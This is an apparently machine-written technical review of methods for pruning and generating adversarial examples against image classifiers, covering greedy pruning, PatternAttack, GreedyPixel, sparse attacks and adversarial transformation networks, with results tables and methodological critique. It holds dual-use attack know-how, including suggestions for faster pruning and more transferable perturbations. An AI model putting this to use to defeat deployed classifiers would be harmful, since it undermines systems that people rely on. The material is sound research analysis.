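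The greedy algorithm's scanning order determines which of the 120 sets it picks. With α = 6, it tries restoring the first six pixels and then the last four, and both attempts fail. With α = 3, it restores the first three pixels, which are nearest the top left, but fails on the remaining blocks. The last pass tests the other seven pixels one by one and restores none of them, bringing the total to 14 calls. If the algorithm scanned in the opposite direction, it would restore the three pixels nearest the bottom right instead. The pixels that stay perturbed therefore partly reflect the scanning order, and should not be taken simply as the ones the classifier relies on.

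In this example, the order affects only which pixels stay changed, but when the changes differ in size it also affects how many do. For example, an attack could change eight pixels, one by 0.9 and seven by 0.3, with each change adding its size to a margin that starts at −2. The final margin is again +1.0, and the perturbation has an L2 distance of 1.2.

| Restored first | Pixels restored | L0 left | L2 left |
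|---|---|---|---|
| The large change | 1 | 7 | 0.79 |
| The small changes | 3 | 5 | 1.08 |

Neither result is better on both measures, so this algorithm, which is meant to reduce both L0 and L2, has no single best answer.

In real networks, the contributions don't simply add up. Some changes weaken the attack, particularly with FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation and so moves some features in the wrong direction. Undoing such a change raises the margin, which may make it possible to undo another change that the algorithm tested earlier and kept. The last pass tests each remaining feature only once, so it can leave unnecessary changes in place.

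The same issue affects the labels Nguyen and colleagues use to train their autoencoder, because those labels come from testing each feature separately. In the ten-pixel example, all ten changes would be labeled redundant, but undoing all ten restores the original image.

A later version of the definition, in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Các phương pháp đảm bảo tính chắc chắn* (Nguyễn, 2023), applies to sets of changes. A vector of changes ζ is redundant if the model classifies x + ζ correctly and x′ − ζ wrongly. The first condition means that the removed changes must not be enough for an attack by themselves. If fourteen pixels had changed in the example above, the attacker could undo seven and keep a margin of +0.1. But those seven alone would also give +0.1, so they are not redundant under this definition.

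### Ranking the pixels before restoring them

PatternAttack (2023), from the same group, generates adversarial images with an autoencoder and then prunes them. It ranks the changed features by their estimated influence on the target label and restores the least influential first, rather than following a scanning order, so restoring the early blocks is more likely to succeed. It stops early if it has restored almost nothing in the last few rounds.

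The thesis gives two kinds of score, both computed at the adversarial example. Mₜ is the model's output for the target label t, and the sum runs over all the other labels:

JSMA: s(x′ᵢ) = |∂Mₜ/∂x′ᵢ| · |Σⱼ ∂Mⱼ/∂x′ᵢ|

COI (coefficient input): s(x′ᵢ) = x′ᵢ · ∂Mₜ/∂x′ᵢ

The JSMA score has one version for features that the attack raised and another for features that it lowered. Both versions set the score to zero if the derivatives have the wrong sign. In the thesis the outputs are probabilities that sum to 1, so when the target label's probability rises, the total for the other labels falls by the same amount. The two factors in the score, the target label's derivative and the sum of the other labels' derivatives, are therefore equal in size, and any nonzero score is the square of the target label's derivative.

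Neither score uses the size of the change. To a first approximation, restoring a feature lowers the target's output by (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂Mₜ/∂x′ᵢ. COI matches this only where the original value was zero, as in the black background of an MNIST digit. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack had already used the better estimate in 2016. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) explains that the attack drops the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change.

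Nguyễn compared both rankings with a random order. On MNIST, either ranking made pruning faster, and on CIFAR-10, pruning converged fastest with the JSMA ranking. These results don't show that a ranked order leaves fewer changes.

The next table compares the average reductions with those of the plain scanning order for the same pairs of labels (9 → 4 on MNIST and truck → horse on CIFAR-10). The transformation network is a modified version of Baluja and Fischer's. The two experiments used different adversarial examples and, on CIFAR-10, different block sizes. PatternAttack's averages also don't separate the ranked orders from the random one, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better.

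| Dataset and attack | Scanning order, L0 | Scanning order, L2 | PatternAttack, L0 | PatternAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 82.4% | 68.1% | 85.7% | 68.5% |
| MNIST, L-BFGS | 82.3% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, transformation network | 94.3% | 56.8% | 96.7% | 65.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner L2 | not tested | not tested | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 84.9% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
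| CIFAR-10, L-BFGS | 87.1% | 66.5% | 95.7% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, transformation network | 88.7% | 66.1% | 89.7% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner L2 | not tested | not tested | 0.8% | 4.5% |

L2 usually falls by less than L0 because it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all the changes have the same size, undoing 84% of them cuts L0 by 84% and L2 by 1 − √0.16 = 60%.

Pruning removed at most 7.9% of the changes made by Carlini and Wagner's attack across the four classifiers in the thesis. That attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds, so it ends close to the boundary and makes few unneeded changes. The large reductions for other attacks therefore depend as much on the attacks as on the pruning. L-BFGS would have left less to prune if it had been better tuned. Nguyễn used a fixed set of six weights instead of searching for a good one, and the highest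 weight, 1, removes the distance term from the objective.

The averages also cover different images, because in the thesis FGSM succeeded on 4% to 22% of the images and L-BFGS on 22% to 38%, compared with at least 98% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. And a percentage reduction doesn't show how far the pruned example still is from the original image. A pruned FGSM example could still be further from the original than an unpruned one from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

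VNU University of Engineering and Technology's *Information on Doctoral Thesis* reports that PatternAttack can reduce the number of changed pixels from hundreds to one. This is a best case, and on average far more changed pixels remain. The largest average reduction on MNIST was 98.0%, for the transformation network on the pair 9 → 7, which would leave about 16 changed features if all 784 had changed. For FGSM on the pair 9 → 4, about 112 remain.

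Nguyễn tested PatternAttack only on small images. If an attack changed all 268,203 features of an Inception image, a final pass over single features could alone need up to 268,203 calls. Stopping early would save some of those calls but leave more redundant changes in place.

### Attacks that look for few pixels from the start

Pruning can only restore features to their original values. It can't enlarge the remaining changes to compensate, so it can miss solutions that change fewer features. In the ten-pixel example, pruning has to keep seven changes of 0.3. If each pixel could move by up to 0.9 with a proportional effect, changing three pixels would be enough, since −2 + 3 × 0.9 = +0.7.

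Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack again after each removal, so the remaining pixels can change to make up for the removed ones. They describe the result as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that no more pixels can be removed but a different, smaller set may exist. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the L0 attack was about as fast as their L2 attack from a single starting point. It changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, which equals the best average from PatternAttack's pruning, although the classifiers and target labels differed.

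Later attacks combine the search and the removal in other ways. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the L0 distance with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can reduce, and sets the least relevant changes to zero at every step. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) is closer to pruning, because it first finds a perturbation with a small L2 or L-infinity distance, then works out which dimensions matter least. On MNIST, it left 47% of the pixels untouched, and its L2 distance was 8.1% lower than that of earlier attacks with the same number of queries.

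The most extreme reduction is to change only one pixel. The group at VNU Hanoi also built an attack that does this on fully connected networks by translating the network into a program and solving for the pixel's new value. Its average success rate was 54.3%, compared with 0.7% for DeepCheck, an earlier tool of the same kind. That attack was untargeted and the networks were simple, so its success rate can't be used to estimate how often changing one pixel would produce a chosen label on a convolutional network.

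Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, work in the opposite direction from Nguyen and colleagues. They start with the clean image and add changes until the label flips:

1. Rank the pixels by the size of the gradient on a surrogate model.
2. For the next pixel on the list, try moving each of its three colour channels up or down by ε. That makes 2³ = 8 combinations and costs eight queries to the target model.
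3. Keep the best combination if it lowers the correct label's lead over the others. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
4. Stop when the classifier gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so a full pass over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. Wang and colleagues compared it with BruSLe, a sparse attack that fixes the number of pixels in advance and had already outperformed the best-known one-pixel attack. All the attacks in the table are untargeted and limited to 20,000 queries. The pixel counts for GreedyPixel are its query counts divided by eight. They are upper limits because GreedyPixel leaves some of the pixels it tries unchanged.

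| Dataset and attack | Pixels changed | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BruSLe | 10 | 98.7% | 367 |
| CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel, any ε | up to 40 | 100% | 318 |
| CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel, ε = 4/255 | up to 250 | 100% | 1,997 |
| ImageNet, BruSLe | 50 | 98.0% | 913 |
| ImageNet, GreedyPixel, any ε | up to 123 | 99.9% | 980 |
| ImageNet, GreedyPixel, ε = 4/255 | up to 1,644 | 60.0% | 13,152 |

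Forty pixels are 120 input features. On CIFAR-10, PatternAttack's pruning left roughly 60 to 375 of 3,072 features for FGSM, L-BFGS and the transformation network. Pruning a crude attack can therefore leave a number of changed features similar to that of a sparse attack, though only on the images where the crude attack succeeded. Those attacks also had to reach a particular label, which is harder.

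GreedyPixel shows more clearly how much a good ranking helps. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, all three versions succeeded every time, but the average number of queries fell from 2,220 with a random order to 1,997 with a surrogate's ranking and 1,510 with the target model's gradients. On ImageNet, where the queries often ran out, success rose from 54.9% with a random order to 60.0% with the surrogate and 86.1% with the target's gradients. Ranking matters most when there are too many pixels to try them all. PatternAttack, which has the target's gradients, was never tested in that setting.

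Changing fewer pixels does not make a perturbation harder to see. Wang and colleagues showed people 50 CIFAR-10 examples from each attack. The participants judged 47 of GreedyPixel's examples, made with ε = 4/255, indistinguishable from the originals, but none of BruSLe's ten-pixel examples. Carlini and Wagner also found their L0 perturbations visible. Sparse attacks have to change each pixel a lot because they change so few. Pruning avoids this problem because it never enlarges a change, but L0 alone is still a poor measure of an example's quality.

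### Whether pruned examples are fragile

In the ten-pixel example, pruning reduces the margin from +1.0 to +0.1. A disturbance that lowers the margin by 0.2 would now defeat the attack, but would not have defeated the unpruned version. The greedy algorithm tends to leave a small margin because it keeps restoring features for as long as the classifier still outputs the target label. Pruned examples will therefore probably transfer less well to other classifiers and withstand less image compression.

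Nguyen and colleagues tested neither, and left the effect on defences to future work. Indirect evidence from other kinds of attack suggests that changing fewer pixels helps an adversarial example withstand defences. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* describes perturbations that spread tiny changes over all the pixels as weak against defences. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) judges JPEG and other compression methods unsuitable as a defence against L0 attacks. But L0 attacks make large changes to a few pixels. A pruned FGSM example has few changes and they are still small, so it may withstand defences less well than the unpruned example.

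Wang and colleagues tested sparse examples against defences. When a diffusion model cleaned the images first, GreedyPixel without a limit on ε still succeeded 36.2% of the time and BruSLe 30.8%. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that changes pixels all over the image, succeeded 21.5% of the time with ε = 4/255. A detector caught 81.9% of BruSLe's examples and 31.5% of GreedyPixel's, though the figure for GreedyPixel fell to about 8% when ε was 4/255. In all these tests, however, the attack continued after the first wrong label until it had used 20,000 queries, so the examples could have built up the margin that pruning removes.

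An attacker who wants the adversarial example to transfer to other models could prune less. Carlini and Wagner's attack continues until the target label leads by a set amount, κ. The attacker could use the same threshold when pruning, keeping a restoration only if the margin stays above κ. With κ = 0.5, pruning the ten-pixel example would remove one change instead of three and leave a margin of +0.7.

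## Training an autoencoder to mark the unneeded changes

The greedy algorithm can call the target model hundreds of times for one image, and its results don't help with the next image. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a trained network to do most of this work in a single pass. Their network takes an adversarial example and gives each input feature a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the attacker can restore that feature. The attacker restores all the high-scoring features at once, then runs a short greedy pass on the rest.

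The researchers knew of no earlier method for improving adversarial examples after an attack, but some attacks already included pruning. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack removes pixels from the perturbation step by step, and *GreedyFool* (2020) describes an attack that adds pixels until the label changes and then removes the redundant ones. Both attacks search from scratch on every image. The new method instead learns from past adversarial examples which changes to remove.

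### The training labels

For each adversarial example x′, the network needs a target s, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per input feature. Nguyen and colleagues build it by testing the features separately:

1. Restore one feature to its value in the original image x and leave all the other changes in place.
2. Ask the target model for the label. If it is the same as for x′, set sᵢ = 1. If it has changed, set sᵢ = 0.
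3. Undo the restoration and go on to the next feature.

A digit with all 784 features changed takes 784 calls, more than twice the roughly 316 that the greedy algorithm might need to prune it.

The network's output g(x′) has the same size as the image. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between the scores and the labels, averaged over the n features:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [sᵢ · log g(x′)ᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · log(1 − g(x′)ᵢ)]

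A score of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum if the feature is redundant and 4.6 if it is not.

The encoder has two pairs of convolutional layers, with 64 and then 32 filters, and halves the width and height of the image after each pair. The decoder reverses this, and a final layer turns its output into probabilities. The MNIST version has about 140,000 weights. Its narrowest layer holds 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 numbers, twice as many as the digit has features, so it doesn't compress the input. It doesn't need to, because copying the input would not produce the right zeros and ones.

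The network receives only x′, not the original image, so it has to infer which features the attack changed. This is easy on the black background of an MNIST digit, where any change shows up as grey. It is harder in a photograph, where a small change to one colour channel looks much like ordinary texture.

### Why the threshold is close to 1

To turn the scores into a pruned example, the attacker picks a threshold δ and restores every feature that scores above it:

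x₁′ᵢ = xᵢ if g(x′)ᵢ > δ, and x′ᵢ otherwise

The target model then labels the result. If the label has changed, the attacker raises δ, which restores fewer features, and tries again. Each new threshold requires only one more call to the target model, because the attacker already has the scores. Once the label stays the same, the attacker runs the greedy algorithm on the remaining changes, with the same starting block sizes as before.

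Nguyen and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.8 and above worked well, and they used 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 in their main experiments. The labels help explain these high values. In the ten-pixel example of the previous section, all ten pixels get the label 1. A network that had learned these labels perfectly would score all ten pixels near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would undo the whole attack.

A feature gets the label 0 only if its change contributes more than the margin by which the target label leads. In an FGSM example well past the decision boundary, few changes contribute that much. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when each score matches how often the label is 1, so a well-trained network gives a feature 0.97 if restoring it alone would make 3% of similar adversarial examples fail. The threshold then has to separate scores as close as 0.97 and 0.99.

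Predicting how much each restoration reduces the margin would be more useful to the attacker than this score. Even a perfect score gives only the chance that one restoration breaks the attack by itself, while the attacker is about to make several hundred together. The test behind each label already measures the drop in the margin, but the 0–1 label doesn't record it. If the drops roughly add up, an attacker could sum the predicted drops and stop restoring before the margin reaches zero.

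There is some evidence that they do. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how single-pixel changes combine during attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Changing one new pixel and restoring another moved the margin by nearly the sum of their separate effects, with a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00. But this test covers only two pixels at a time, and small departures from the sum could build up over hundreds of pixels.

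### Success and quality

The target models were LeNet-5 on MNIST, with 98.8% test accuracy, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with 76.2%. Nguyen and colleagues attacked one pair of labels on each dataset, making LeNet-5 classify nines as fours and AlexNet classify trucks as horses. They used three attacks: FGSM, box-constrained L-BFGS and a modified version of Baluja and Fischer's transformation network. They trained a separate marking network for each attack, using about 6,000 adversarial examples for 300 epochs, and kept about 1,000 more for testing.

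In the next table, success means the target model still gave the target label after the network's restorations, before the greedy pass. The reductions are for test examples after the greedy pass. The network's figures are all averages over the three thresholds.

| Dataset and attack | Success, training | Success, test | L0 cut, network then greedy | L0 cut, greedy only | L2 cut, network then greedy | L2 cut, greedy only |
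|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 97.2% | 90.4% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, L-BFGS | 89.3% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| MNIST, transformation network | 95.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.4% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L-BFGS | 87.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, transformation network | 87.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 66.1% |

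The test success rates of 81.3% to 92.2% are informative only alongside the share of changes that the network removed at the same threshold, δ. At δ = 1 the attacker restores nothing, so the label can't change and success is 100%. Nguyen and colleagues' plot for FGSM on MNIST shows success climbing to nearly 100% as the threshold approaches 1. Raising δ after each failure would therefore always succeed eventually, if only by ignoring the network's output. The table's reductions don't isolate the network's share, because they also include what the greedy pass removed.

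In the same series of plots, the reductions in L0 and L2 also grew as the threshold rose to a little over 0.9, and fell slightly only when it was very close to 1. A higher threshold restores fewer features, so it can't increase the network's own reduction on an image where both the lower and higher thresholds succeed. The improvement has to come from images that failed at the lower threshold, or from the greedy pass. The greedy pass is a plausible source because it can only undo changes. If a low threshold has used up the margin by restoring influential features, the greedy pass can't reapply those changes and undo a larger number of unimportant ones instead.

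The combined method beat the greedy algorithm alone on quality in 8 of 12 comparisons, but their averages over the six rows were almost equal. The mean L0 reduction was 86.0% with the network and 86.6% without it, and the mean L2 reduction was 68.3% for both. The abstract gives 56% as the lowest L2 reduction, but that figure is for the greedy algorithm alone. The largest L0 difference was for L-BFGS on CIFAR-10, where the combined method left 16.1% of the changes in place and the greedy algorithm left 12.9%, so the combined method's examples had about a quarter more changed features.

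The results should be nearly equal whether or not the network is any good, because the greedy pass then removes the unneeded changes the network missed. A network that marked hardly any changes would lead to almost the same result as the greedy algorithm alone, but it would take just as long.

### Speed

So the running time is the better test of the network. The next table gives the seconds needed to process the roughly 1,000 test examples, excluding training time.

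| Dataset and attack | Network | Greedy pass after it | Total | Greedy only | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 1.1 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 80.3 | 5.7 |
| MNIST, L-BFGS | 1.2 | 27.6 | 28.8 | 98.3 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, transformation network | 1.4 | 20.1 | 21.5 | 120.2 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 3.7 | 29.1 | 32.8 | 250.8 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-BFGS | 3.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 261.1 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformation network | 3.4 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 254.5 | 3.9 |

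The combined method was three to eight times as fast. The network must have removed a large share of the changes, or the greedy pass would have taken longer. That pass still takes up 89% to 96% of the combined method's running time, so a faster network would hardly help. A more accurate one would help only up to a point, because the greedy pass has to test every change it keeps.

This limits the speed-up if each call to the target model takes equally long. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, 14.7% of the changes remained, and the greedy pass had to test all of them at every block size. It therefore needed at least 14.7% of the greedy algorithm's worst-case number of calls, so the speed-up could be at most 6.8. The reported speed-up is 7.6, so something besides the number of calls must have contributed.

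The way failures were handled may be the reason. In the same row, the average L0 reduction of 85.3% is larger than the success rate of 81.3%, which would be impossible if failed examples counted as no reduction. Either the averages leave out the failed examples or the greedy algorithm pruned them from the start. If the timings also leave them out, the second step ran on about a fifth fewer images than the baseline. Counts of calls per image would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues report only seconds.

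The paper also omits a baseline that needs no training or labels. All three attacks can use the target model's gradients, so the attacker can estimate how much restoring each feature would lower the margin by multiplying the size of the change by the derivative, which takes one backward pass. The attacker could sort the features by this estimate and use binary search to find how many of the least important ones to restore together, which takes about 10 calls on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. The greedy pass would follow as before.

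The quality of such a ranking would depend on the target model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the same estimate with the true effect of restoring a pixel. The rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 on four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 0.43 on an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.36 for five models but no more than 0.25 for the other seven. The attacks in that paper push a few pixels to extreme values, where a linear estimate is least accurate, so the estimate should be more accurate for the small changes FGSM makes.

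### How new the test images were

The unseen examples in these experiments came from the same attack, target model and pair of labels as the training examples. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a network trained on FGSM examples on L-BFGS examples, or one trained on nines and fours on any other pair. A dataset with ten labels has 90 ordered pairs, so covering them all this way would take 90 networks for each attack.

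Some of the test images may not have been new either. CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 images of trucks, and the experiments used about 7,000 adversarial examples of trucks for each attack, so some images must have supplied more than one, for instance with different values of ε. Nguyen and colleagues kept the test examples out of the training set, but they do not say whether the two sets came from different original images. Two adversarial versions of one image would have similar labels, so having one in each set would make the test easier.

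Success was 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points lower on test examples than on training examples, with the widest gaps for FGSM. This looks like mild overfitting. It is also weak evidence that the network responds to individual images, because a fixed list of features can't memorise particular examples and should do about equally well on both sets. The gap doesn't show whether that response is useful on new images.

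### Testing whether the network reads the image

An earlier section described the right control, a fixed list of features that the attacker restores in every image of the class pair. Nguyen and colleagues did not test one. In their setting the best list is easy to compute, because the score that minimises binary cross-entropy without using the image is simply the average label. The experiment would go like this:

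1. For every feature, average the 0–1 labels over the 6,000 training examples. The result is one map of scores for the whole class pair.
2. Prune the test examples with this map instead of the network's scores, using the threshold rule and greedy pass unchanged.
3. Choose thresholds at which the map and the network have the same success rate. Then compare how many changes each removes before the greedy pass, and how many calls that pass needs.
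4. Prune each test example with the scores that the network produced for a different one.

If the network saves no more calls than the map, it has learned only where redundant changes usually are, and the attacker can use the map instead. If it beats the map and the swapped scores do clearly worse than the right ones, it is using information from the individual image. The swap is needed because the network could also beat the map by finding a better fixed list than the average labels.

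On MNIST, the map could come close, since Gupta and colleagues' fixed perturbations worked well there. A convolutional network is not well suited to storing a list of positions, because it applies the same filters everywhere and can infer position only from the image and its borders. But a network that learned only to mark positions far from any stroke would already cover much of the background. On CIFAR-10, where fixed perturbations did much worse, the network has more to gain.

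Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, ran a similar control on a related problem. They trained a network to mark the part of an image that a classifier relies on, then checked whether the tightest box around the marked area matched the object. The error was 36.9% for their network and 46.3% for a rectangle that always covers the middle half of the image. The rectangle also beat two published methods, whose errors of 48.1% and 57.8% would have looked respectable without this comparison.

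Dabkowski and Gal also found that their network had learned a shortcut. It always marked the dominant object instead of the class the user asked for. They fixed this by asking for an absent class 30% of the time during training, in which case the correct output was an empty mask.

### Training a mask on its joint effect

Their training method also avoids the trouble with one-at-a-time labels. The network outputs a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and the edited image mixes the original X with a replacement A, such as a blurred copy:

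Φ(X, M) = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The loss has four terms. They penalise a large mask, a ragged mask, a low probability for the class when only the marked part remains, and a high probability when that part is gone. No pixel has a label of its own. The gradient passes back through the classifier, so the network learns from the effect of the entire mask.

This carries over to pruning almost unchanged. With the adversarial example as X and the original image as A, a mask value of 1 keeps a change and a value of 0 restores the feature, which is the threshold rule in a continuous form. A network could then learn to keep as few changes as possible while the target label stays likely:

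minimise λ · average(M) − log Mₜ(x′ ⊙ M + x ⊙ (1 − M))

Here Mₜ is the target model's probability for the target label, and λ sets how strongly training favours a small mask. Each training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the target model per example, instead of one call per feature. The loss doesn't need Dabkowski and Gal's penalty on ragged masks. They needed it because a finely patterned mask can fool the classifier by itself, which ruins an explanation but is no problem for an attacker.

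One problem with a continuous mask is that a value such as 0.3 shrinks a change without removing it. He, Wang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, where a network attacks clean images. One decoder outputs the size of each change, another outputs a mask, and the two are multiplied to give the perturbation. During training, with probability one half, they rounded each mask value to 0 or 1, and they let gradients through only the unrounded values. An extra loss term pulled the values towards 0 or 1.

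With this training, a threshold of 0.5 works. Without the rounding, the attack's success rate against Inception v3 fell from 61.2% to 19.9% at nearly the same number of changed pixels. Penalising the perturbation directly, with no separate mask, left 82.9% of the pixels changed. He and colleagues explain that such a penalty brings the changes close to zero without removing them.

He and colleagues also give some evidence of redundancy on large images. With changes limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, their network fooled Inception v3 on 99.1% of images by changing 39% of the pixels, while an earlier network that changed 99% of them fooled it on 91.6%. Changing fewer pixels lowered the success rate, to 87.7% with 14.5% of the pixels changed and 71.4% with 8.0%. This is not strictly pruning, because the network also chooses new values for the pixels it still changes.

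In one comparison, they trained the same architecture separately on each test image. With no limit on the size of the changes and about 0.47% of the pixels changed, this raised the attack's success rate against Inception v3 from 61.2% to 87.1%. Transfer to ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell from 63.8% to 44.0%. The network trained on many images had apparently not learned weaknesses specific to one image and one model, and what it had learned transferred better.

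### Recent mask predictors

Attacks in this family are still in use. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, study three of them, including He and colleagues' network. All three add λ times a sparsity penalty to the loss, but it is hard to predict what share of the pixels the network will change for a given λ. They therefore adjust λ after each pass through the training data, raising it if the network changed too many pixels and lowering it if the network changed too few.

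With a goal of 10% of the pixels, this raised the average success of He and colleagues' network on five unseen convolutional models from 25.2% to 40.8%. A second attack improved from 33.0% to 42.1%. The third, which allows changes only in regions that the source model's internal features mark as important, hardly changed. The feedback can alter how many pixels its network uses, but not which pixels it is allowed to use.

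With a fixed λ, the second attack dropped 31% to 44% of its chosen pixels from one pass to the next. Song and Jung tested whether these were good positions by putting the dropped pixels back and comparing the result with adding the same number of random ones. In the middle phase of training, restoring the dropped pixels gave a success rate 5.9 percentage points higher on average, so the network had been discarding positions that were better than chance. Random pixels are a weak baseline, however, because a fixed list of generally useful positions would also beat them.

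Song and Jung also found that these networks control the number of changes only on average, a problem that a single threshold is likely to share. When they counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 10% of the pixels in that image, over 60% of the perturbations from two of the networks exceeded the limit. The two networks' success rates across ten target models fell to 6.4% and 8.0%, below the 12.8% to 13.6% of the better per-image attacks. Feedback on λ raised the rates to 15.7% and 13.7%. The remedy is simpler for pruning, because the attacker can adjust δ separately for every image, using a call each time.

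*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with a method closer to Nguyen and colleagues'. It trains a detector of AI-generated video on deliberately disturbed inputs, using a scoring network to predict which pieces of a video's internal representation to disturb. Like the marking network, the scoring network learns from targets computed separately for each input. Its targets are real-valued scores based on gradients, which keep the differences in size that 0–1 labels lose. A piece scores highly if it reveals which generator made the video but matters little to the decision between real and fake. Backward passes compute the scores for all the pieces together.

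### Checking a mask after the fact

Mask predictors can be wrong on individual inputs, and these errors are hard to notice when the masks serve as explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a learned mask predictor is an additional model that needs its own validation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes a worse failure that can occur when researchers train the classifier together with the network that selects its inputs. The selection can then come to encode the answer. Pruning avoids this second failure because the target model stays fixed.

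Pruning is also easy to check, because one model call shows whether the target label survived. Explanations have no such test, so Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, trained a further model to estimate which one-pass explanations were poor, then improved those by combining them with a slower method. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure likewise uses the label check to catch failures and the greedy pass to improve the result.

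However, the check detects only masks that restore too much. When a mask restores too little, only the greedy pass finds the changes that the network should have marked, and it takes one call per block.

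## Autoencoders that turn a new image into an adversarial one

Unlike the marking network in the previous section, the networks in this section produce the whole adversarial image and have no adversarial examples in their training data. At each training step, the network alters an ordinary image, the target model classifies the result, and a loss compares that classification with the one the attacker wants. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the frozen target model to update the attacking network's weights.

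The network therefore doesn't have to match the particular perturbation that another attack found. Any small perturbation that works is good enough.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer train a separate network g for each target label t. It minimises, summed over the training images,

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where f is the target model. The first term is the distance between the two images, and β sets how much distortion costs. The second is the distance between the target model's output probabilities and a goal, which the reranking function r computes. Without the second term, g would be an ordinary autoencoder.

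The simplest goal would be a probability of 1 for the target label and 0 for all the others. Baluja and Fischer instead keep as much of the original output as they can. They set the target label's value to α times the largest probability and rescale the list so that it sums to 1. With three labels, the third as the target, and α = 1.5:

- original output: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)
- third value replaced by 1.5 × 0.7: (0.7, 0.2, 1.05)
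- all values divided by their sum, 1.95: (0.36, 0.10, 0.54)

The third label now leads and the other two keep their order. The L2 distance from the original output to this goal is 0.56, compared with 1.16 for (0, 0, 1), so the network has less to change. The drawback is that the target label leads only narrowly. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label at first, the goal is roughly 0.6 for the target label and 0.4 for the correct one. The two labels tie if the output is 0.1 too low for the target and 0.1 too high for the correct label, and training doesn't reward a larger lead.

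Baluja and Fischer tried three architectures on an MNIST classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Each figure in the table is the average success of ten networks, one per target digit.

| Attacking network | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional, with up-sampling | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

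Lowering the penalty on distortion raises the success rate but makes the digits look less like the originals. Baluja and Fischer show this in pictures but give no average distances, so we can't compare the 95.9% success rate with that of a per-image attack at equal distortion. The reranking worked as they intended, with the correct label coming second in at least 91% of the successful attacks.

Some test digits were harder to attack than others, so failures clustered on them. When Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 digits through all ten networks of one setting, 283 fooled the classifier every time. About 177 would have done so if attacks toward the nine wrong labels had each succeeded independently 82.5% of the time.

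The attacks also worked far less often on classifiers they were not trained on. Adversarial digits that fooled the original classifier 82.5% of the time fooled four others between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time. A classifier with the same architecture but different initial weights was no easier to fool than the rest, at 15.7%.

Training one network against three classifiers at once raised its success on the two classifiers left out of training. At β = 0.005, success rose from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other. Part of this gain may have come from larger perturbations. The new loss has three label terms and one distance term, so if the terms are added, distortion has a third as much weight relative to success as before. The results on the original classifier fit this explanation. With β = 0.010, the second architecture in the table improved from 61.8% to 89.9% success,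 about what it had reached with β = 0.001 when trained against a single classifier.

### Whole images or only perturbations

The networks above output a complete image. Baluja and Fischer also tried networks that output only a perturbation G(x), which they add to the input:

g(x) = tanh(x + G(x))

The tanh keeps every feature between −1 and 1. (Taken literally, it also dims a white pixel from 1 to 0.76 when G is zero, so G has to correct for this before it changes anything else.)

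They compared the two designs on Inception ResNet v2, an ImageNet classifier that misclassifies 19.9% of ordinary images. They trained 20 networks, each on 128,000 images, and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the share of test images that the classifier gave the target label.

| Output | Architecture | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | First layers of the target model, then up-sampling | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
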